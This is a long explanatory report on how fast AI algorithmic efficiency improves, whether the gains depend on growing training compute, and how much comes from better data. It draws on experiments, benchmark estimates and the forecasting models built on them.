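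Forethought also notes that much of the value of reinforcement learning probably lies in helping models with problems unlike those they trained on, which researchers have no agreed way to measure. The results also depend on all the earlier choices of data and training. Companies publish little about how much compute they use after pretraining, and Anson Ho concludes in an essay for Epoch AI that the public data are too sparse to establish even a reliable growth trend.

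Forethought nevertheless thinks reinforcement learning and other important methods used after pretraining are rather likely to be strongly scale-dependent, though it stresses that the evidence is inconclusive. Some dependence on scale is plausible because reinforcement learning needs early successes and small models plateau at a low level. But this doesn't show that the gain keeps growing well above the minimum scale, as the transformer's gain over the LSTM appears to do. The current evidence fits just as well with a method that needs a minimum scale and then gives every larger model the same 10-fold gain.

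## How much of the gain came from better data?

Better training data probably accounts for a modest part of the 22,000-fold gain, because that estimate is based on how well models predict a few fixed texts. Better data seems to matter much more for scores on benchmarks, the sets of questions and tasks that developers use to compare models. In one small-scale experiment with benchmark scores, six years of better data saved about three times as much compute as six years of changes to the model and its training.

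### The rival account

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that forecasters should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of calling everything except compute "algorithmic". Millidge credits data with a large fraction of recent progress. Developers used to train on nearly uncurated web pages. They now filter those pages for quality, pay experts to write questions and exemplary answers, and have AI models write synthetic text. They also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs.

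Millidge's main example is Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 model. It has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the improvement almost entirely to more data and to data much closer to what benchmarks test. He compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century, and expects that Llama 2 would still do better than Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008. Developers also spend heavily on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

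This evidence is suggestive at best, and Millidge describes the argument as "theoretically just vibes". Qwen3's training set was bigger as well as better, so the comparison doesn't hold compute fixed. Companies' spending on data shows that they value it, but not how much compute it saves. Millidge also writes mostly about the period since 2022, which barely overlaps with the years covered by the 22,000-fold estimate.

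### Why loss misses much of the benefit

Adding a million worked mathematics problems to the training data should raise a model's mathematics scores, but it will hardly improve the model's predictions of the Wikipedia articles that Ho and colleagues used as test texts. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes likewise expects better data to improve benchmark scores and practical usefulness, but probably not perplexity.

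*LLMs on the Line* (2025) gives experimental support for treating the two measures differently. It found that the relation between a model's loss and its benchmark performance depends mostly on the pretraining data, and that changing the architecture, tokenizer, model size or optimizer has little or no effect on it. A better architecture that lowers the loss should therefore raise benchmark scores by a predictable amount, while better data can raise them even if the model's loss on some fixed text stays the same.

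Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of better data, partly because a model's perplexity depends on the text they test it on. They roughly estimate that data contributed a gain of up to 3-fold. Including the full 3-fold would raise their total from 3,360-fold to about 10,000-fold. On a log scale, data would then account for 12 percent of the total, and the transformer and the allocation correction together for 78 percent. Even if data explained the whole 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000, its share would be only 19 percent.

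### Crossing recipes with datasets

Millidge proposed testing this directly by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. In September 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published such an experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one public training recipe, which includes the architecture, optimizer, initial parameter values and learning-rate schedule. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a set of web pages that a trained classifier picked as the most useful.

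Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best model size at each budget. All the models used the same tokenizer and read 2,048 tokens at a time. Because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different datasets, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
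|---|---|---|
| Recipe alone | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Data alone | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Both, measured together | 1.57 | about 15 |
| Both, if the separate gains multiplied | 1.9 | 44 |

The joint gain is only a third of the product of the separate gains, yet Patel and Han report that recipes and datasets hardly interact. Across all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset, trained with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a formula that adds one number for the recipe and one for the dataset explained 88 percent of the variation in scores.

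The two results are compatible because the formula compares scores at one compute budget, while a compute-equivalent gain compares budgets at one score. The 2019 system reaches a certain score with 10¹⁹ FLOP. With 2025 data, the 2019 recipe reaches that score with about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and switching to the 2025 recipe lowers this to about 6.7 × 10¹⁷, a 1.25-fold gain. With 2019 data, the same switch lowers the requirement from 10¹⁹ to 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a 3.7-fold gain. The new recipe therefore saves much less compute in the smaller runs with 2025 data, which are well below the budget at which Patel and Han tested for interaction.

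The gains would multiply only if each improvement added the same number of points at every compute budget and scores rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. The first condition fails if new recipes help less in very small runs. The second fails if scores rise more steeply at small budgets, where a given number of points would then save less compute. Noise may also contribute, since Patel and Han trained each of the 49 combinations only once.

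Because the gains from data and the new recipe don't multiply, data's share depends on the order of the changes. If the new recipe comes first, data adds a 4-fold gain, about 52 percent of the total on a log scale. If data comes first, its share is 92 percent. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, is 72 percent. Data has the larger share in every case, but the often-quoted ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is less reliable than it seems.

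The experiment could not measure the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. It also could not measure the gain from the allocation correction, because Patel and Han chose a well-balanced model size for every combination. Those two changes matter most in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, so the result concerns only the smaller changes that came afterwards. It agrees fairly well with the component ablations, in which modernizing a transformer also produced only a severalfold gain.

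Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think its main contribution was to make large training runs possible by preventing numerical instability and memory shortages. Few of these problems arise at 10¹⁹ FLOP. They also expect careful data selection to matter more for small models, which have little capacity to spare for poor text. They tuned only the learning rate thoroughly, so the error bars understate the uncertainty in the recipe gains.

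The measured gain also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, scored much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that this material helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would give very different numbers. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, models trained with the recipe of the open model GPT-NeoX scored lower on the benchmarks than models trained with GPT-2's recipe, but had a lower loss on held-out educational text.

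In one respect, the experiment may understate data's contribution. Most of the datasets are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and Patel and Han did not test synthetic or expert-written text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) is about a more targeted kind of selection that could raise benchmark scores further. It compares 11 datasets using more than 500 models.

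### Does better data help less in larger runs?

Better data also produced substantial gains in experiments with larger models. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) fixed the training recipe at each of five scales, from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, and varied only the dataset. Their best dataset, DCLM-Baseline, contains the 10% of cleaned web pages that a simple classifier rated highest. They trained the classifier on instructions with answers and on popular explanations from a Reddit forum.

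| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | Core average (22 tasks) | Extended average (53 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline, 7B | 0.28 trillion | 50.8 | 48.9 | 31.8 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 49.2 | 34.1 |
| DCLM-Baseline with code and mathematics, 7B | 2.6 trillion | 63.7 | 57.1 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 15 trillion | 66.2 | 57.6 | 46.3 |

The first model used a seventh of Llama 2's compute and scored five points higher on MMLU, the exam-like test. But it did slightly worse on the core average and clearly worse on the extended average. The third model came close to Llama 3 with 6.6 times less compute.

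These ratios overstate what data contributed, because both Llama models trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. According to Chinchilla's formula with the refitted constants, Llama 2's sevenfold compute advantage is equivalent to only about a fourfold advantage in training that balances model size and data, and Llama 3's is equivalent to about a 2.5-fold advantage.

Gundlach and colleagues use the same study to put the gain from DCLM-Baseline at 10-fold, but note that most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. DCLM-Baseline, which gave the largest gain, was published in 2024, too late to have contributed to the 22,000-fold estimate.

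Datasets kept roughly the same ranking across scales. The correlation between scores at the smallest scale and scores at 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP was 0.84, and it was higher for the scales in between. The size of the gains may still change with scale, but differences between datasets persist in larger runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia's tests of 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, or about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. Nvidia's own dataset averaged 60.1 on ten tasks, against 57.0 for DCLM-Baseline and 53.2 for another filtered dataset, FineWeb-Edu. That spread was larger than the benefit of the new architectural component that the paper studies.

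With enough compute, however, filtering could become harmful because it throws text away. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared training on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with training on five filtered versions of that sample, repeating the text when necessary. The strictest filter kept 2.1 percent of the sample, or about 14 million tokens.

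The unfiltered sample was the worst choice at low compute but the best at high compute, provided that the model had at least 330 million parameters. Mohri and colleagues also added web pages with the words in random order. This hurt small models, but most versions of the mixture eventually helped a model with 330 million parameters. A large model can apparently learn some things from poor text, such as which words tend to occur together, without losing what it learns from good text.

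This is consistent with DataComp-LM, where the supply of web pages was so large that even a strict filter left plenty of text. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, the filtered text ran out, and repeating it brought less and less benefit. They estimate that for all of Common Crawl before 2023, unfiltered text would beat text filtered with RefinedWeb, a standard set of filters, at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining runs of 2025. The estimate is a long extrapolation, because the full collection has about 240 trillion tokens, 24,000 times more than the largest sample they tested. They still expect filtering to be important when compute is scarce.

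### Gains borrowed from a larger model

Distillation can produce large measured gains. In the essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho cites DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's performance while using 3 percent of its training compute, an apparent gain of more than 30-fold.

But DistilBERT could not have been trained without BERT. If training BERT takes 100 units of compute, training both models takes 103, so a developer who needs only one model saves no compute. If ten small models learn from BERT, each takes 13 units, including a tenth of BERT's compute, and the gain is about 8-fold. Researchers likewise overstate the gain from synthetic text if a larger model writes it and they count only the smaller model's compute.

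Distillation also does little to advance the most capable models, since it mainly transfers abilities that a larger model already has. Ho thinks data probably accounts for most of the recent efficiency gains, but isn't convinced that the numbers support this. Some researchers have tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, and they still find very fast progress.

### Data or method?

Even when one model is much more efficient than another, published information is often not enough to tell whether data was the reason. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, the reply to Byrnes, compares Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model family, with two open families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, with roughly a tenth of the compute, even though it had too many parameters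 for its data. The reply presents this as a large gain made without distillation or data aimed at benchmarks, although DeepMind's paper describes no algorithm that would obviously explain it.

Byrnes answered that the data could explain it. DeepMind had 2.1 terabytes of text from books, about 20 times as much as there is in the Pile, the dataset both open families trained on. It also had 2.7 terabytes of news. But Byrnes thinks better tuning or unpublished techniques are just as possible, and concludes that the comparison is weak evidence either way.

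Patel and Han's experiment slightly favours the data explanation, since the Pile did badly there on similar kinds of questions. But their models were tiny, and they had to extrapolate to estimate the Pile's gain. A proper test would train models with the Pythia recipe on DeepMind's data and with DeepMind's recipe on the Pile, which outsiders can't do without DeepMind's data. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with any estimate that assumes steady progress, because the older models were the more efficient ones.

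The distinction between better data and better methods is sometimes unclear. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found a way to reach the same loss with 5.17 times less text by making repeated passes over the data, using stronger regularization (which discourages a model from memorizing its training text), and combining several large models. The models learned more from each token, although the text was no better. Better methods and better data can both reduce the number of tokens a model needs, so we can infer little about data quality from Ho and colleagues' statistical fit, which seemed to show that progress came mostly from data efficiency.

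### If data gains change with scale

If gains from data are the same at every scale, developers with small budgets benefit as much as those with large ones. Suppose better data brings a 12-fold gain at every amount of compute, and this gain carries over to loss. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that other changes bring about a 20-fold gain for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, so data would account for 45 percent of the combined gain on a log scale. At the 2023 budget, where the other changes bring a 3,360-fold gain, data's share would be 23 percent. Progress from data could also continue without larger training runs, which would weaken the claim that most algorithmic gains need growing compute.

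If the gains from better data shrink with scale, as Forethought suggests for filtering, small experiments overstate how much better data helps the largest models. The decline could be slow, though. If a filter's gain fell by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, from 12-fold at 10¹⁹ FLOP to no gain at 10³⁰, it would still be about 6-fold at the 2023 budget and 2-fold at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Better data would then help developers with less compute more, partly offsetting the transformer's tendency to favour those with the most.

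Data gains could also grow with scale. If the scaling exponent depends on the training text, as some of the work described earlier suggests, a better dataset could make the scaling line steeper. Gains from synthetic text could depend on scale in another way, because a larger teacher model may produce better text. A small developer could then make fast progress on a fixed budget, but only while someone else kept training larger models.

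## How fast is progress when training compute is held fixed?

If most algorithmic progress came from the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM, two transformers trained a few years apart with the same compute should perform nearly equally well. Comparing such models is the most direct test of the claim. When researchers measure loss, progress at fixed compute looks slower than the historical trend but faster than the claim implies. When they measure benchmark scores, progress looks much faster, at several-fold a year.

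### The prediction

For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate total progress of about 20-fold, including the switch to the transformer. That is less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law over ten years. Forethought uses the first version of their study to compare a developer whose compute grew along the historical path with one who used 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout.

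| Training compute, 2017 to 2025 | Total gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Growing along the historical path | 21,400 | 7 months |
| Fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155 | 13 months |
| Fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, without the switch to the transformer | 2.6 | almost 6 years |

The last row shows the 2.6-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to everything except the transformer and the allocation correction. The allocation correction adds almost nothing at this scale. The transformer accounts for the remaining gain of about 60-fold, which developers got once, when they switched to it. After that, efficiency should have grown by only about 13 percent a year for a developer with fixed training compute.

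The totals for small runs are uncertain. The first version of the study gives the 20-fold figure for 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Forethought gives 155-fold for the same compute. The revised fits, with a 2-fold gain from mixture of experts, imply about 180-fold if the transformer uses 10¹⁸ FLOP and about 50-fold if the LSTM does. But nearly all of this uncertainty is about the size of the transformer's one-off gain, so it hardly affects the prediction for later years.

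The prediction also leaves out gains from data and tokenizers. If it included Gundlach and colleagues' highest estimates for both (3-fold and 1.6-fold), the predicted gain since the transformer would be about 12-fold over eight years, or 37 percent a year.

The test also works on larger models, because two transformers trained with equal compute both have the transformer's compute-dependent advantage over the LSTM. For large models from before 2022, the only adjustment needed is to include the allocation correction in the prediction.

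### Matching GPT-2 for $73

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000. By early 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could match its average score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks with nanochat, a small open-source model. Training nanochat took three hours on eight H100 chips and cost $73. These are Karpathy's figures, which Byrnes quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months.

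That is close to the pace of the 22,000-fold estimate, but it is a fall in dollars, not in operations. Byrnes offers a guess at how it might divide up:

| Source of the saving | Guessed factor | Log share | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% | Price of an operation |
| System optimization | 2.5 | 14% | Time per operation |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% | Number of operations |
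| Better data | 8 | 33% | Number of operations |

The hardware factor comes from Epoch AI's estimate that operations per dollar rise by 30 percent a year. System optimization means fitting the software to particular chips, for example by moving less data or using less precise numbers. Under this breakdown, the number of operations fell 40-fold, and the rest of the saving came from cheaper and faster operations. Better learning algorithms would have contributed only 26 percent a year.

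The split isn't independent evidence for slow progress, because Byrnes took much of the picture of slow algorithmic progress from Gundlach and colleagues, then looked for factors that would fit both that picture and the 600-fold total. Byrnes didn't check the details and says only that the story seems "at least plausibly consistent" with nanochat.

Patel and Han's experiment provides a rough check. They found that better recipes and data together gave a gain of about 15-fold between 2019 and 2025, also measured by benchmark scores in small models. If that figure applies to nanochat, Byrnes's 40-fold is too high, and hardware and system optimization together contributed about 40-fold instead of 15-fold. This is possible because, as Byrnes notes, newer chips suit transformers better in ways that their rated speed doesn't fully reflect.

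The distinction matters for future progress because savings in time per operation are limited by the chip's maximum capacity. Byrnes thinks system optimization can make a hastily written training program perhaps 20 times faster on given hardware, and one that engineers have already worked on for months perhaps 3 times faster. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold, but that need not mean 700 times fewer operations.

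### A race to a fixed loss

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, removes some of these complications. Contestants compete to train a small language model in the least time, using the same hardware (eight H100 chips) and text from the same collection. The target is a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text rather than a benchmark score.

The starting point was Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, which took 45 minutes. By early 2025, the record was about 3 minutes, and training tokens had fallen nearly 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. Since the time fell about 15-fold, most of the saving seems to have come from learning more from each token, not from processing tokens faster. Some improvements saved only time, such as a 9 percent speed-up Byrnes mentions from updating PyTorch, the software library the contestants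 use.

A 14-fold gain in under a year, at less than 10¹⁹ FLOP, is weaker evidence against slow progress in small models than it looks. The starting recipe resembled GPT-2's, so contestants could quickly adopt improvements that other researchers had found over the previous five years. Spread over the six years since GPT-2, the gain is about 55 percent a year. The starting run also used about 80 tokens per parameter, more than a well-balanced run needs, so part of the saving came from correcting that. Contestants also tune everything to one small model and one target, so some of their improvements may not help at other sizes.

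Even so, 55 percent a year is well above the predicted 13 percent. The cruder check by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which tracked the compute needed to match two early transformers, also found faster progress than predicted. Its halving times correspond to gains of 104 and 65 percent a year, though those rates include the effect of better data.

Much of the speedrun's progress also came after mid-2023, when Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction ends. The Muon optimizer, for example, came out of this contest in 2024. The speedrun therefore doesn't refute their account of 2012 to 2023, but it makes it risky to assume that progress in small models will stay slow.

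### GPT-3's compute, five years later

In the 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho makes a similar comparison between two larger models, GPT-3 and OpenAI's 2025 model gpt-oss-20b. Both were trained with the same amount of compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, the exam-like test.

The compute-equivalent gain is how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to reach the newer score. Ho's essay estimates this from the relation between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. The result is a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year, which compounds to between 32-fold and about 3,100-fold over five years.

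Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply a much smaller gain. Excluding the transformer and the allocation correction, the improvements combine to 2.6-fold. The correction adds a factor of 1.6 to 3.0 for GPT-3's actual size and data, which makes the predicted gain 4- to 8-fold. Tian and colleagues' formula implies that mixture of experts gives roughly 10-fold at this scale for very sparse models, instead of 2-fold. Using 10-fold would raise the prediction to between 20- and 40-fold, which only just reaches the low end of the measured range.

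The measured range could be too low or too high. The later GPT models in the comparison had better algorithms and data as well as more compute, so the relation overstates the effect of compute. GPT-3's developers would then have needed even more compute than estimated, and true progress was faster. But the range could also overstate progress, because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, and a comparison of training compute leaves out the extra compute it uses on each question. OpenAI may also have trained it partly on the outputs of a larger model.

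### Estimates from many benchmarks

A single pair of models may be unrepresentative, and a single benchmark soon becomes too easy to measure further progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues get around the second problem by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. If C equals D, the model scores 50 percent. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can compare models that have no benchmark in common. On this scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

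Next, they relate capability to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimate k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family used one training recipe at several sizes. The average is 0.168. With this slope, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, leaving out those known to be distilled. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

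e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This also implies that capability at fixed training compute would rise by about 0.3 units a year. At that pace, models with GPT-4's training compute would reach GPT-5's capability in about three and a half years.

The estimate depends heavily on k. A smaller k means that compute accounts for less of the improvement in capability, so algorithms and data account for more. The Llama 2 family gives k = 0.20 and a gain of 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and 20-fold a year. Across the families, estimates range from 1- to 50-fold a year.

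In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls, without estimating k. Scher measures capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks, and sets a threshold at every five points. For each threshold, Scher finds the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, then fits a line to the falling compute. The median fall across thresholds is 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the thresholds Scher considers more reliable is 57-fold, the source of the title's 60×. Scher's overall judgement is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2- to 200-fold.

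| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosetta Stone, main | Slope from three Llama families | 6 | 1–50 |
| Rosetta Stone, alternative | Slope from all models with known compute | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
| Rosetta Stone, alternative | Regression on compute and date | 20 | 7–40 |
| Rosetta Stone, alternative | Falling compute within bands of capability | 10 | 2–400 |
| Scher | Falling compute at index thresholds | 16 | 2–30,000 |

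The ranges aren't directly comparable. Some are statistical intervals, and others are the lowest and highest results across families, bands or thresholds.

Scher's highest figure, 30,000-fold a year, shows how a few models can distort a rate. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points, and it used an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with much less. Scher points out that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another model with unusually high compute, accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. The commenter withdrew the objection but still thought that the method overestimates progress.

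Neither study can show whether gains depend on scale. Ho and colleagues say they have too few frontier models with very different amounts of compute to test this. They do report how fast capability rose among models with nearly equal compute, at 19 levels between about 10²³ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The median rise was about 0.4 units a year. If we group the levels, the median is 0.3 below 10²⁴ FLOP, 0.5 between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, and 0.4 above that. There is no clear trend, but each level has only three to ten models, and many models count towards more than one level. All of the models are also far larger than those in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

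The results are still relevant to the claim because they compare transformers with transformers. Even a gain of 2.7-fold a year is much faster than the 13 to 37 percent that Gundlach and colleagues' figures predict.

### Why benchmark scores improve so fast

Part of the discrepancy comes from reasoning models, which appeared in the middle of the period these estimates cover. In their earlier estimate, Ho and Berg put the gain from the move to reasoning at about 10-fold. A gain of 6-fold a year compounds to about 90-fold over two and a half years. Removing a single 10-fold step leaves about 9-fold, or 2.4-fold a year. Reasoning models are real algorithmic progress, but they shift some of the compute from training to use.

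Scher compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and used about a tenth of the training compute. With reasoning switched on, it clearly outperforms the older model, but it generates so many more tokens that it costs more to run, despite being smaller. The base versions, before the later stages of training, perform about equally well, which is still a tenfold reduction in training compute for similar performance. Mixture of experts could explain much of this reduction, because the newer model uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token, while the older one uses all of them.

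Distillation is harder to assess because companies rarely say whether they trained a model on another model's outputs. Ho and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main estimate. Including them lowered the gain slightly, from about 6-fold to about 5-fold a year, so known distillation doesn't explain the fast pace. But some distilled models probably remain in the data, and Ho and colleagues suspect that even leading models, such as OpenAI's o3, were distilled.

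Scher includes distilled models on purpose, because the estimate concerns catch-up, the speed at which developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute, and developers will normally use existing models to help them. This is reasonable for catch-up, but the estimate doesn't show how fast progress would be if nobody's compute grew, because developers would then have no larger models to learn from.

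Developers may also train for the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report results on with benchmarks that they don't. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equal to about five months of progress at fixed compute, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test can detect special attention to particular benchmarks, but it would miss a general effort to train models on exam-like questions, because that would raise scores on both groups.

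*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, examined that broader possibility with more than 50 base models. At equal pretraining compute, models released after November 2023 scored higher than older ones on MMLU and on a test of school mathematics. After the researchers gave every model the same additional training on questions of the relevant kind, the newer models no longer had a significant advantage. On these two tests, most of the apparent progress at fixed compute seems to have come from practice with the type of task. The study doesn't cover reasoning models or the harder benchmarks of recent years.

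Scher's index may have a similar bias, because it heavily weights recent benchmarks and tasks in which a model uses software tools. Scher notes that hardly anyone was training models for such tasks two years earlier. An old model may therefore score low because its developers had other aims, not because they needed more compute. Scher defends the choice by saying that people now care about these tasks.

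In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho thinks that training for benchmarks should make us only slightly more sceptical that progress is fast, since models generalize somewhat beyond the tests. Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain this improvement, because their gains over older algorithms grow only when compute does. Ho considers better data the more likely explanation.

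### Does the claim hold for loss but not for capabilities?

The evidence divides roughly along that line, though not cleanly. The table sets the prediction beside the measured yearly gains.

| What was compared | Measure | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction since the transformer, without data and tokenizers | Loss | 1.13 |
| Prediction with the highest estimates for data and tokenizers | Loss | 1.37 |
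| NanoGPT speedrun, spread over the years since GPT-2 | Loss | 1.55 |
| Published models matching two early transformers | Loss | 1.65–2.0 |
| Patel and Han, new recipes and new web data | Benchmarks | 1.57 |
| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | Benchmarks | 2–5 |
| Rosetta Stone, main estimate | Benchmarks | 6 |
| Scher, median | Benchmarks | 16 |

Measured by loss, progress since the transformer has been slower than the roughly 3-fold a year implied by the 22,000-fold estimate, which supports the view that growing compute inflated the historical trend. But progress has also been faster than one would predict from the list of known changes, so Gundlach and colleagues probably underestimate the combined effect of small improvements.

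Patel and Han measured benchmark scores but found a gain close to those measured by loss, which suggests that the choice between loss and benchmarks isn't the only thing that affects the estimates. Their models had no reasoning training, distillation, or synthetic or expert-written text. The much faster estimates come from finished commercial and open models, whose developers could use all of these. The claim that progress needs growing compute therefore fits best for pretraining on ordinary text and worst for the later stages of training and the data made for them.

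However, those later stages may depend on scale. Every estimate of fast progress describes models trained on a fixed budget while the rest of the field was using more compute, so their developers could learn from larger models and the results of larger experiments. No published comparison shows how quickly benchmark scores would have improved if the whole field had been limited to the same compute.

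## What does the answer change in forecasts of AI?

If most efficiency gains depend on training runs getting larger, algorithmic progress should slow when compute growth slows. Many forecasters instead assume that algorithms improve at a steady yearly rate, whatever happens to compute. The two assumptions lead to very different predictions if developers run short of money or electricity, or if governments limit the size of training runs.

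### Multiplying compute by algorithms

Forecasters often project how much training compute developers will be able to afford, then multiply it by the expected gain from algorithms. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, for example, predicts "physical FLOP" from investment and hardware prices and adjusts it for algorithmic progress to get "effective FLOP". According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra made a similar conversion and put the median date for human-level AI at 2050. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites an argument that this date was more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated algorithmic progress.

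In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2- to 6-fold a year. They warn regulators that at the upper end of current estimates, developers could reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. That range fits a gain of about 2- to 3-fold a year, since the upper estimate of 6-fold a year would compound to about 1,300-fold in four years. They also expect capability gains to depend more on algorithms if investment falls. But if algorithmic gains need growing compute, a fall in investment would reduce those too.

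Algorithmic gains that depend on scale can distort a forecast even if compute keeps growing. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows 625-fold in four years, which lowers the reducible loss by 45 percent in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling law for the modern transformer. A forecaster who also multiplies compute by 3 for each year of better algorithms will expect a fall of 63 percent. If that factor of 3 mostly reflects the transformer's widening lead over the LSTM, the forecaster is counting the same gain twice, because the transformer's scaling law already includes it. The error is smaller if researchers have kept improving the transformer itself, as comparisons at fixed compute suggest they have.

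### If training compute stops growing

Suppose training compute stays at its current level for four years, and algorithms had previously brought a 3-fold gain each year. The table shows what four views of algorithmic progress would predict.

| View of algorithmic progress | Gain per year after the halt | Gain over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of compute | 3 | 81 |
| Half as fast without growing training compute | 1.7 | 9 |
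| Only the scale-invariant changes on Gundlach and colleagues' list | 1.13 | 1.6 |
| Limited by compute for experiments, which also stops growing | 1.9, falling to 1.2 | 4 |

"Half as fast" means half the pace on a log scale, which is roughly what Forethought inferred from the first version of the study. This pace best matches the comparisons of loss at fixed compute, which found gains of about 1.6- to 2-fold a year. Benchmark scores have improved much faster, which is the main reason to doubt the lower rows. However, a general halt would leave developers without ever-larger models to learn from.

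The last row involves a different kind of dependence, in which a shortage of compute for experiments slows down invention itself. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe this with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute available for experiments. β measures how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. The figures in the table assume that λ is 1 and that fivefold yearly growth in experimental compute had sustained the threefold gain.

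Whitfill and colleagues use the equation to predict the time horizons of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human professional. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they predict that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

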